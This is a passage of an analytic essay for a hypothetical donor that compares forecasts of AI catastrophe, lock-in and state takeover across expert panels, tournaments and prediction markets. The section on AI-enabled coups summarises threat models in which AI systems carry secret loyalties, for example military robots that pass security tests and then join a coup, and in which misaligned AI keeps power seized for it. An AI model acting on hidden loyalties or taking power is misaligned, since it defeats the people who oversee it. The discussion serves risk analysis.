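The Forecasting Research Institute set up a standing panel in June 2025 because a tournament's forecasts become outdated after it ends. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who come from universities, AI companies and policy organizations. They answer a new set of questions roughly every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The panel repeats some questions, so readers can see how forecasts change. In 2025 the experts gave a 32% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as the printing press or the industrial revolution, which is close to the definition of transformative AI used here. By spring 2026, according to the Institute, they gave 35%.

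The ninth round, from May and June 2026, comes closest to Ruth's question about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios for AI progress. By 2030, AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

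| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts place half the risk in the rapid scenario after 2050, at least twenty years after AI has overtaken the best humans. Their forecasts don't support donors who think everything is decided as soon as transformative AI arrives.

It is also surprising that the median panelist gives a 10% chance of catastrophe assuming very fast progress, when the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% without that assumption. The tournament's experts included researchers who specialize in existential risk, while the panel draws heavily on economists, computer scientists and policy staff. The choice of experts seems to affect the estimate at least as much as the assumptions they are given. To estimate the chance of extinction, Ruth could apply the ratio from 2022, when the AI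 experts thought extinction was a quarter as likely as catastrophe. That gives 2.5%, to which she would have to add her own estimate for a permanent loss of human power without mass death.

Other questions in the round concern politics. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. This is not an estimate of lock-in, because those regimes might not be permanent. The experts also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A government can do that without interfering with anyone's savings or taking over a company, so this figure doesn't measure the risk of state takeover.

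The tenth round asked about benefits, and the answers suggest that most possible outcomes lie between annihilation and limitless plenty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) reports that, even with rapid progress by 2030, the median expert expects tuberculosis, AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050. That is far fewer than the 2.5 million in 2023, but donors would still have many deaths to prevent. Rich economies would be growing at 5% a year and poor ones at about 6%, and people would be roughly as satisfied with their lives as they are now.

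It is hard to know how seriously to take that forecast. In the scenario, machines outperform the best humans at nearly everything by 2030, yet the forecast has rich countries growing two decades later only about as fast as a strong emerging market does today. Poverty, regulation and weak health systems might slow growth that much, as some panelists argued. Others may have started from the historical trend and raised it slightly. The median expert still gave a one-in-ten chance that growth in rich economies would reach 10% or more.

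### Twenty-three percent of panelists

The panel's best-known number needs a correction. The original version of the paper by Murphy and colleagues said that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, rather than how likely each scenario was.

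Suppose Anna is certain that in 2030, 23% of the panel will choose rapid, 49% moderate and 28% slow. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance that AI will be so impressive that everybody chooses rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. If Ben reports the average he expects, he and Anna both answer 23% for rapid, even though he sees a 23% chance that rapid wins the vote and she sees none. If he instead reports the result he thinks most likely, he answers zero. Readers therefore can't work out from the answers how likely each forecaster thinks rapid is to win.

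Murphy defended the wording at first. Judging the forecasts by the panel's later verdict gives the Institute a basis for rewarding forecasters, and Murphy thought it fair to describe the answers as the probability that a scenario best matches reality. By early December 2025, the Institute had corrected the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The 2022 tournament used a similar incentive but avoided this problem because participants gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of what others would forecast.

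Bouchard also objected that even the slowest of the three scenarios assumed too much progress. In it, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours, and household robots can make coffee. Anyone who expected less had to choose "slow," and seeing the scenarios may have biased other answers toward faster progress.

The error doesn't affect the 2% and 10% in the ninth round, which are ordinary probabilities conditional on a scenario. But Ruth can't get an overall risk by weighting the 10% by 23% and the 2% by 28%, because the 23% and 28% aren't the chances of the scenarios. She needs an arrival forecast from another source.

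### Track records

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers, so it is possible to check who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Several were about AI. On four tests of its abilities, these are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

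| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were less accurate every time. The four results clearly aren't independent, since language models that improve faster than expected will beat all four forecasts at once. A ratio of between 2 and 4 to 1 in the experts' favor is therefore more sensible than the roughly 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent.

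Even that may overstate the experts' skill. They overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters did. They predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts expect more from the technology they study, which was right for AI and wrong for carbon capture. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend.

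The correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their concern about existential risk were all close to zero. So Ruth can't adopt the most accurate participants' view of 2100, because they don't share one.

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress this badly probably also put its arrival too late, which makes their estimate of overall risk too low. But even if she corrects for this fully by treating AGI by 2070 as certain, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 rises only from 0.225% to 1%, a sixth of the experts' 6%. The remaining disagreement is about what AI does after it arrives, and a mathematics score has almost no bearing on that.

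Epoch AI, a research group, checked forecasts that 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals and readers of AI newsletters, made at the start of 2025 about where AI would stand by the end of the year. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to something extremely bad, so they were far more worried than the superforecasters. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for two demanding tests of research and mathematics, and fairly close for two of the other three tests. They were much less accurate about AI's effects on business and public opinion. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the total was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Those who expected machines able to do every job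 by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

All of Ruth's shares are forecasts of consequences, and this group's forecasts were off by a factor of two or three after one year. The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If the AI Futures Project is right about when transformative AI will arrive, Ruth will have to decide what to do with her money well before that question resolves.

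## Prediction platforms

Anyone can forecast on a prediction platform at any time, and everyone can see the current result, whereas tournaments end and expert panels publish when their organizers are ready. Metaculus collects probabilities from its members, combines them and scores each member for accuracy. On Manifold, members trade shares in outcomes using a play currency called mana, and the price of a share serves as the probability. Both platforms have questions that divide 100% probability among the same five AI futures. These futures differ in what AI does as well as in how good they are, so Ruth can learn somewhat more from them than from the researchers' five bins.

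### Five worlds

The futures come from *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak. The format comes from a 1995 paper that named five worlds for the possible answers to a famous problem in computer science.

- In AI-Fizzle, progress soon runs out of steam, perhaps because better AI costs too much to run. AI ends up mattering about as much as nuclear power, whose early promise is still mostly unfulfilled.
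- In Futurama, AI brings a change on the scale of the industrial or information revolution. People still use it as a tool, and it does much more good than harm.
- In AI-Dystopia, the technology is about the same, but it increases surveillance, destroys jobs and enriches a tiny elite. Rulers no longer depend on people who could refuse their orders.
- In Singularia, AI improves itself without human help until it resembles an alien civilization. It treats people kindly and gives them unlimited abundance.
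- In Paperclipalypse, an equally powerful AI is hostile or indifferent to people, and humanity dies out.

Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) opened in January 2024 and resolves in January 2050. In July 2025, 230 people had forecast:

| World | Forecast | Forecast without AI-Fizzle |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | – |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 30.7% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 28.0% |
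| Singularia | 20% | 22.7% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 18.7% |

The last column treats AI-Fizzle as the case in which transformative AI never arrives, and divides each of the other forecasts by their total, 88.3%. Both columns add up to 100.1% because of rounding. Replacing Ruth's invented 15% share for catastrophe with 18.7% would raise her chance of catastrophe within ten years from 9.5% to 12%.

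By late 2025, 245 forecasters on Metaculus put Futurama at 29.9%, AI-Dystopia at 26.3% and Singularia at 18.3%. That left 25.5% for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together, down from 28.3% in July. If both fell by the same proportion, Paperclipalypse was at about 15%, or 17% after rescaling.

The rescaling assumes that the other four worlds all count as the arrival of transformative AI, which is doubtful. Transformative AI has to match the industrial revolution, but Futurama includes some futures where the change is only as large as the information revolution. If half of the Futurama futures are too small to count, the catastrophe share rises to 22% and the AI-Dystopia share to 33%.

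The forecast for AI-Fizzle also implies an 88% chance that AI will transform the world by 2050, more than twice the 40% implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. One reason may be that none of the five worlds fits a person who expects steady progress and transformative AI in 2070. Such a person might choose Futurama for lack of a better option.

### From worlds to a donor's outcomes

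Paperclipalypse is the only world that maps onto a single donor outcome, and even there the match is incomplete, because catastrophe also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose all power. The other three could each be several things:

| World | What it could be for a donor |
|---|---|
| Futurama | Residual, success or state takeover |
| AI-Dystopia | Lock-in, state takeover or residual |
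| Singularia | Success, lock-in, monetary transformation or catastrophe |
| Paperclipalypse | Catastrophe |

Singularia is the hardest scenario to classify. The AI is safe, so Ruth's safety fund has nothing left to do. Everyone has all they want, so money buys little. If the machines make all the important decisions forever, however kindly, the future is locked in, and some people would say that humanity has lost its power. The classification hardly matters for Ruth's decision about saving, since her fund is useless in every case, but it matters a great deal for her decision about what to fund, because she might want to bring about a Singularia with safe AI and prevent one in which humanity has lost its power.

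AI-Dystopia raises the opposite problem. If the elite can never be removed, Ruth's money is useless. If the regime is bad but removable, she can still spend money on problems such as mass unemployment and political imprisonment. Someone judging the question in 2050 will be able to see the surveillance but won't know whether it will last.

If every Futurama future belongs in the residual, the residual is 31% when every AI-Dystopia future is permanent and 59% when none is. Given Ruth's 10% hazard and 7% growth, a dollar saved for ten years has an expected value of $1.11 in the first case and $1.45 in the second. She should save in both cases, whereas the two readings of the survey bins led to opposite conclusions.

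Her break-even point is a residual of 22%. If that residual can come only from the Futurama futures, her money has to remain useful in nearly three-quarters of them. That seems plausible for a donor with broad interests, since Aaronson and Barak expect AI systems in that world to still cause harm sometimes, mostly through human negligence or malice. But if a fund can pay only for AI safety, governments and companies might already cover that work.

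Aaronson and Barak did not intend their list of worlds to be exhaustive. They expected that the future might mix several worlds or move from one to another, and that two people might classify the same future differently, one as Futurama and the other as AI-Dystopia. When the physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where cyborgs fit, Aaronson replied that they could belong to Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one thinks life as a cyborg is heaven, hell or neither. A donor's five outcomes should be defined so that classifying a future doesn't depend partly on taste, as it does here.

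### Sixteen percent or one percent

Other Metaculus forecasts of extinction are far lower. Soon after the five-worlds question opened, the blogger Scott Alexander noticed that Paperclipalypse stood at 11%, while the site's forecast of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was only 1.5%. Paperclipalypse has to happen by 2050 and is one way for humans to go extinct, so it can't be more likely than extinction by 2100. In *Do Prediction Markets Have An Election Problem?*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander guessed that different people had answered each question. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* had already given the same explanation for similar inconsistencies on the site.

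The gap has not closed. will_aldred (2024) asked Metaculus members *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* as part of a series about the world after AGI. The forecast was 2% in October 2025 and 1% a year later, with 168 forecasters. The five-year limit explains some of the gap, because an AI might take longer than that to kill everyone, but it can't explain a separate forecast of 2% for AI reducing humanity below 5,000 people by 2100.

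A third set of forecasts is also too low to be consistent with the 16.5% for Paperclipalypse, which requires everyone to die. In June 2026, Metaculus members put the chance that AI would be the cause of a global catastrophe, if one occurred, at 25%. They put the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity at 30%. Even if a global catastrophe were certain, multiplying the two would give only a 7.5% chance of AI killing that many people.

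How a platform combines forecasts matters as much as who makes them. In 2024, when 70 people had answered Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, the median was 1% but the mean was 13.2%. Half the forecasters said 1% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 25%, which the headline figure of 1% doesn't show. If Ruth gave every forecaster equal weight, she would use the mean, which is about 13 times as high as the median.

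Questions with few forecasters can produce unreliable estimates. On Metaculus, 29 people put the chance that high-level machine intelligence turns out extremely badly for humanity in the long run at 59.6%. The 2,704 researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023 gave a mean of 9%.

### The same worlds on Manifold

Two Manifold markets use Aaronson and Barak's worlds, and both run until 2150. In the first, *Which AI future will we get?*, prices changed a lot between September 2024 and August 2025. The table shows four readings, ordered by the number of people who had traded.

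| World | 44 traders | 51 traders | 55 traders | 69 traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 5% | 20% | 0.7% | 6% |
| Futurama | 18% | 22% | 38% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 31% | 9% | 18% | 9% |
| Singularia | 23% | 33% | 34% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 22% | 16% | 9% | 30% |

These prices moved on very little trading. Between the second and third readings on Manifold, AI-Fizzle fell from 20% to 0.7% and extinction from 16% to 9%. Total trading volume rose by 351 mana over that period, about a third of the 1,000 mana the site was offering new users. The later jump in extinction from 9% to 30% took at most 2,178 mana of trading. Nothing that happened in AI during that year justified roughly halving and then tripling the chance of human extinction.

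The other market, Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, looks much steadier, mainly because hardly anyone traded between the two readings. Extinction stood at 7% with 73 traders and again with 77, and only 137 mana was traded in between. Even so, Singularia fell from 43% to 38% and Futurama rose from 30% to 36%.

With AI-Fizzle excluded, the most recent prices give a catastrophe share of 32% in the first market and 8% in the second. Ruth's chance of catastrophe over ten years would be 20% using the first market or 5% using the second, although the two web pages are nearly identical.

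### One dominant power

Lock-in might be more likely if a single AI system became far more powerful than its rivals. The forecast on Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) was 33% in late 2025, with 59 forecasters. A singleton is a single dominant power. In 2024 the forecast was 50%, with 54 forecasters and a range from 17% to 74%. Either the five newcomers were very skeptical or some earlier forecasters changed their minds.

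The "singleton" question is settled by economic output, although the word suggests a world government. According to Pfau, an alignment researcher who quoted the rule, the answer is yes if one AI system accounts for more than half of world output within five years of the first transformative AI. That could happen in a world with free elections, where millions of competing firms rent the system as a commercial product. A dictatorship could also last forever with an AI that produced only a tenth of world output. The 33% therefore can't be used as the share for lock-in, or even as a limit on it.

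Metaculus members gave much lower odds of dominance in will_aldred's series. They gave a 6% chance that one AI company would dominate the world economy five years after AGI, and also 6% on the series question *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* Different assumptions about growth may explain much of the gap between these forecasts and the 33% on the singleton question. The singleton question requires an AI that raises economic growth to 20–30% a year, while the median growth forecast in the AGI series is 7.4%, and slower growth gives competitors more time to catch up.

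Manifold's market *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* was trading at 64%. It defines dominance as being more powerful than any single government, which is closer to what a donor fears. However, only 18 people had traded in it, and its creator will decide how it resolves.

### Governments, dictators and money

Prediction platforms have more questions about state takeover than about any of the other risks. On Metaculus, 82 forecasters collectively gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of a US AI company or project before 2029 (*Will the US government take control of any US AI company*, 2025). Kalshi, where people bet real money, has a version that runs until 2030, and PredictMarketCap (2026) reported a price of 37% on March 18. A month later, according to Octagon AI, the price rose nine percentage points in a day.

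The Kalshi price implies a hazard of about 12% a year. Earlier, Ruth used 1% a year for a state takeover that comes before transformative AI. Using 12% instead would give a 49% chance that, within ten years, a takeover ends her influence before transformative AI arrives. That is far too high, because the market covers any private AI company or project, however small. The US government could take over one struggling laboratory without affecting Ruth's fund or her access to the people who run the others.

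Manifold's prices for a US government takeover of an AI company vary with how takeover is defined. *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* had 84 traders and a price of 30% for this happening before 2030. *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* had only nine traders. Its prices for at least one company being nationalized by 2030 were 78% for a soft form and 47% for a hard form, whose criteria include majority federal ownership. Metaculus has a similar question, which three people had answered by June 2026.

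In October 2026, Metaculus members gave an 11% chance that the group that builds the first AGI will be part of a government project. This may be the most useful number for Ruth's state takeover share. In late 2024, they had given 12% for a nationalized organization in Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*. Both forecasts assume that AGI arrives, as a share does, but they leave out any government that steps in afterwards and include projects that leave private donors alone.

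There seems to be no public question on whether AI will make a dictatorship permanent. The nearest is *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?*, also by will_aldred, where 36 people gave an estimate of 13%. This probably refers to the share of people who will live in liberal democracies. About 1.05 billion people did in 2023, also 13% of the world's population. If so, the forecasters expect almost no change in that share five years after AGI. But the estimate doesn't cover how long the undemocratic governments would last.

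There also seems to be no question on whether money will keep its influence, though Metaculus members do forecast how much of it people will have. In *Five years after AGI, how rich will the richest person in the world be?* (2024), 32 people gave an estimate of $1.45 trillion, but a forecaster who expects dollars to be worthless has no sensible way to answer it. By July 2026, 181 people had answered *Five years after AGI, will there be universal basic income?* and put the chance at 25%.

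The same series offers some support for a large residual. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) explains that most of the 33 questions assume AGI does not cause extinction. The median forecasts for five years after AGI are a population of 8.79 billion and an extreme poverty rate of 6.5%, which together suggest about 570 million extremely poor people. A donor with savings could help them if money still had influence. The poverty forecast comes from only 35 people, and five years may be too soon for the largest changes.

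Prediction platforms have only loose proxies for success. A 2020 Metaculus question on whether there will be a positive transition to a world with radically smarter-than-human AI stood at 50%, with 451 forecasters, and won't resolve until 2300. Even a positive transition might require large safety donations for decades. In a Manifold market on whether AGI will lead to a utopia or to a concentration of power, 48 traders had put utopia at 60%, concentrated power at 31% and anything else at 9%. The market closes in 2029, and one trader asked what would happen if AGI hadn't arrived by then.

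### Why nobody corrects the prices

In a good market, anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by correcting it. This doesn't work here for several reasons, and the long wait alone would be enough to prevent it. Suppose a trader is certain that humanity will survive and sees extinction at 30% in the first Manifold market. A share that pays 100 mana in 2150 if humanity survives costs 70. The trader would make a 43% profit, but over 125 years that is about 0.3% a year.

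Exploiting the gap between the two Manifold markets is even less attractive. If extinction costs 7 mana in one and 30 in the other, a trader can buy extinction in the first and survival in the second for a total of 77 mana, and one of the two shares should pay 100. Over about 120 years, that is a return of 0.2% a year. One trader has pointed out the duplicate market as a chance for arbitrage.

People who trade in such markets are mostly betting on how other traders' estimates will change. When someone asked what the point of buying shares was, another trader answered that the perceived probability might rise. A buyer can profit from such a rise without having any opinion about 2150.

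Extinction creates a further problem because nobody will be there to collect. Suppose trader beliefs give world i a probability pᵢ, and a unit of money received in that world has a value vᵢ to the trader. Cash kept out of the market also becomes useless in a world where money is useless, so the fair price of a share in world i is

pᵢvᵢ ÷ Σ pⱼvⱼ

The table applies this formula to the July 2025 Metaculus forecasts, as if traders with those beliefs were betting real money.

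| World | Belief | Price if money is useless after extinction | Price if money is useless in Singularia too |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 14.1% | 18.6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 32.4% | 42.6% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 29.5% | 38.8% |
| Singularia | 20% | 23.9% | 0% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |

So a market of selfish, well-informed traders would put the chance of extinction at zero and overstate the chance of ordinary futures in which money keeps its value. Prices of 7% and 30% show that Manifold users are spending mana to express opinions. The problem also affects Metaculus, even though nobody bets there. Members who care only about their scores have no reason to give extinction more than a token probability, which may be part of why the site's direct forecasts of it are so low.

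Readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed a partial remedy for the wait, in which a trader could bet $100 of 2050 money by putting down only $10 today. The immediate objection was that no amount of future money would be worth anything if AI wiped out humanity. Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060, what will have contributed* instead closes after about a week and returns everyone's mana. If humanity survives until 2060, a moderator restores the bets and settles them. This avoids tying up mana in the meantime, but if humanity goes extinct, the traders' only reward is whatever bonuses and bragging rights they earned beforehand.

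Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, created markets on AI death tolls short of extinction, because survivors can collect on those. The prices form a curve that a reader could extend toward extinction, but the extension would be mostly guesswork, since an accident that kills ten million people and an AI that sets out to kill everyone may have little in common.

Someone also has to decide which world has arrived. The creator of the first Manifold market calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market and plans to use its probabilities as a guide when resolving it. This is circular, because traders who pushed Futurama to 80% would make it more likely that their own bets would win. In the other market, Manifold's moderators will give their opinions in 2150. *Long list of AI questions* proposes a "resolution council" for questions that only opinion can settle, which would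 at least reduce the power of a single judge.

Unclear rules are common even for shorter questions. Pfau guessed that a third of AI questions on Metaculus and two-thirds of those on Manifold were ambiguous enough to shift his own forecast by more than ten percentage points. Such frequent ambiguity makes the disagreement between 7% and 30% seem less surprising.

Platforms that use play money can still forecast well. In forecasts of the 2022 US elections, Manifold did better than every real-money market in a comparison that Alexander discussed, and Metaculus beat the forecasting site 538. Still, Jake Gloudemans, who won a Metaculus forecasting prize, wrote that he turned 500 mana into 8,500 in three months on Manifold by relying on intuition and deliberately doing no research. If mistakes that obvious persist in questions that settle within weeks, the prices for 2150 deserve very little trust.

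### What the platforms are good for

Prediction platforms respond quickly and in public. The market probability of a government takeover of OpenAI rose by 15 percentage points on the day in June 2024 when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay series predicting a government-run AGI project. Traders found its argument persuasive and changed their bets within hours. It is unclear whether so large a move was justified, since they were responding to an argument and not to a new event.

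Metaculus' median forecast for the first general AI system, from about 1,900 people, also changed a lot in 2026, moving from February 2033 in June to November 2030 in October. These dates imply constant hazards of about 10% and 17% a year. Ruth could reasonably use such a forecast to update her hazard rate between expert surveys, although a system could pass the question's tests of general AI without transforming the economy. Pfau thinks Metaculus' record makes it as trustworthy as superforecasters, and cites a comparison in which it did better than they did on AI.

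That record covers questions whose answers are already known. *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* advises readers to defer to the community on short-range geopolitics but to examine the reasoning behind long-range forecasts before giving them much weight. Grantmakers who use the site's forecasts had often asked for more comments for the same reason. The writer put the chance of doom at about 60%, while the median forecast for extinction five years after AGI was 1%. A donor can learn more by finding out why the two numbers differ than by averaging them.

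## Lock-in and state takeover: arguments, history and recent government action

Nobody seems to have polled forecasters on permanent regimes, so Ruth has to base her lock-in share mostly on a theoretical argument from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They reason from what advanced AI would make technically possible, and no historical data can test their conclusion yet. She has more evidence for state takeover, because governments have seized companies and private property many times, and the US government intervened repeatedly in the AI industry in 2026.

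### How a regime could outlast its rulers

Past regimes ended because rulers died, successors wanted something else, soldiers stopped obeying or foreign armies invaded. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove all these causes, roughly as follows:

1. The founders store their goals digitally. Error correction, which uses spare data to detect and repair damage, can keep a detailed statement of those goals intact indefinitely. If the technology allowed it, they could also store simulations of their own minds, for later guidance on cases they hadn't foreseen.
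2. AI systems run the institution and pursue those goals. They don't age, and if one copy starts to drift, others can compare it with the original and restore it.
3. AI systems also do the work of police and soldiers, so people can't bring the regime down by refusing to cooperate.
4. Copies in many places protect the institution from natural disasters.

If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could probably pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

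No nation in history has lasted nearly as long as a lock-in could. Dickens's *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* cites an estimate by Anders Sandberg that nations have about a 0.5% chance of ceasing to exist in any given year. At that rate, a nation has less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. An even chance of lasting a million years would require a yearly risk about 7,000 times lower.

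Ruth's decision depends on whether money can change anything while the regime lasts, not on whether it lasts a million years. If she plans to spend her fund over four decades, even a state with the ordinary 0.5% annual risk has an 82% chance of lasting that long. In the 1980s, George Soros's foundation gave photocopiers to Hungarian libraries and universities under a communist government, which made it harder for the state to control what people read. A regime with AI censors and AI police would leave far fewer opportunities of that kind, even if it collapsed after a century.

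### From possible to probable

*AGI and Lock-in* examines whether lock-in is feasible. Lock-in happens only if somebody gains enough power, wants to fix the future and succeeds. Suppose Ruth gives these steps invented chances of 30%, 50% and 60%, each assuming the previous step has happened. Her lock-in share is then 9%. If the paper's technical argument fully convinced her and she raised the last figure to 100%, the share would rise only to 15%.

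Riedel's definition makes the first step demanding. *What is lock-in* defines values as locked in when a single AGI-run authority at the top of the world order has values that don't change. Metaculus forecasters gave a 33% chance to a single dominant AI, but that figure can't be used as the probability of this step, because the question measured economic output. Ruth's category is also broader than Riedel's, because three rival blocs that had each frozen their own institutions would shut her out as effectively as one.

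The economist Bryan Caplan is one of the few people to have estimated the probability of something similar. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He would lower that to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and raise it to 25% if it fell to one. These were guesses about one especially cruel form of lock-in, and Caplan didn't assume AGI would arrive, so Ruth shouldn't use any of them as her share. But the 250-fold difference between the last two figures suggests that the risk depends almost entirely on whether rival countries survive.

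Competition is also the main reason to doubt that values would stay fixed. A reader commenting on *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* pointed out that old institutions have often survived by giving up their original values. The Catholic Church promotes quite different things today than it did in the eleventh century. An organization that refuses to adapt has a handicap that its competitors don't. Dickens replied that an organization with stable values can still gain ground if it spends slowly enough for its wealth to grow faster than the economy. That might work for a patient foundation, but a state also has to survive competition with its neighbors. If several powers have advanced AI, each will be under pressure to change whatever puts it at a disadvantage.

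Karnofsky's series of essays on Cold Takes argues that this may be the most important century in history, partly because AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he lists lock-in among the series' weakest points and calls his treatment of it hand-wavy, with no in-depth technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-in* largely fills that gap on whether lock-in is feasible, but not on whether anyone would get the chance to bring it about, or want to.

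The argument also assumes that AI reliably does what the founders want. If it doesn't, the AI may keep power for itself, which would be a catastrophe. Ruth therefore can't set her shares for lock-in and catastrophe independently. If she becomes more pessimistic about controlling AI, she should move some of her lock-in share to catastrophe. If control improves, she should move some of it back, because a would-be permanent ruler needs an obedient AI. A donor who pays only for technical safety research could make lock-in more likely, unless somebody also works on who gives the AI its orders.

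### Coups that need few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group, or even one person, could gain that much power. Dictators today depend on soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their decisions, and either group can refuse. The report considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense. Such AI would weaken this check in three ways:

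- Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them alone.
- Developers could build in secret loyalties that are hard to detect. For example, military robots might pass every security test and then take part in a coup.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to the capabilities that a coup requires.

In its summary, *AI-enabled coups* identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the most likely coup plotters. They could succeed even in established democracies.

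*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes three routes to power. The last column of the table counts only the first event that ends Ruth's influence.

| Route | How the group takes power | What probably ends Ruth's influence first |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup | It turns existing armed forces against the government | Lock-in if nobody can remove the new rulers from the start; state takeover if they seize private money while their position is still weak |
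| Self-built hard power | A private group builds its own AI-controlled forces | Lock-in, because the group has no legal power over her account until it has won |
| Autocratization | An elected leader uses AI to dismantle checks and balances | State takeover, because the leader can cut off foundations years before the regime becomes permanent |

Autocratization is the route that leaves donors the most time. An elected leader who wants to get rid of the courts and the press has to weaken them step by step, and for much of that period Ruth could still pay for lawyers and journalists. After a coup by a private army, she might have no time at all. Donors can therefore need opposite spending plans for these two futures, even if the dictators are equally permanent.

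A coup started by a human could end with AI keeping the power it seized, which would count as catastrophe rather than lock-in or state takeover. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* at the forum LessWrong argues that a human attempt to seize power would make it much easier for misaligned AI to take over. The plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and they couldn't easily have other people supervise those systems. Ruth should therefore divide any estimate of the chance of a coup among at least three outcomes: catastrophe, lock-in and state takeover.

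Coups might also come before transformative AI, because a system could outperform human experts at hacking and military planning before it had transformed the economy. A takeover at that stage belongs in a separate hazard, like the earlier one for state takeovers before transformative AI arrives.

Davidson and his coauthors don't seem to have published a probability, and their argument has some obvious weak points. Secret loyalties matter most if armed forces hand real control to AI before anyone can inspect it properly. Exclusive access lasts only while rivals remain behind, and a lead of a few months may not be long enough to build an army. A head of state already has an army, so this objection is weaker against the other two routes. The report gives Ruth a good reason not to put lock-in near zero, but it doesn't help her choose between 5% and 20%.

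### Three meanings of state takeover

A government could take control of AI companies, confiscate private or charitable wealth, or restrict what donors may fund. These actions affect Ruth differently, and a government can take one without the others, though people often call all three "nationalization."

In December 1917, the US government took over the country's railroads to move troops and supplies. It paid the owners for the use of their lines and returned them in 1920. If a government took over AI companies in the same way, Ruth would still have her $10 million. She would lose influence only if the officials in charge ignored outside researchers and nobody else's decisions mattered. Grants to inform those officials might become more valuable than anything she could have funded before the takeover, though grants to persuade a company to adopt safer practices might suddenly become worthless.

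Confiscation is simpler. After the Russian revolution, the Bolsheviks took over banks, factories and land, and an owner with assets only in Russia had nothing left to give. A government could also target foundations but not other investors, perhaps by freezing the foundations' accounts.

Restrictions on giving can have almost the same effect without taking any money. In 2015, the MacArthur Foundation, a large American grantmaker, closed its Moscow office after Russia passed a law against "undesirable" foreign organizations. Its endowment was safe in the United States, but it could no longer continue its work in Russia. For Ruth, the equivalent would be a law against funding independent tests of AI systems. She could still spend the money on malaria, so whether this counts as a state takeover depends on how broad her fund's purpose is. As with success, a fund only for AI safety is much more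 exposed.

### How often governments take everything

Dickens collected several historical rates in 2020. The ten-year figures below assume that each rate stays constant.

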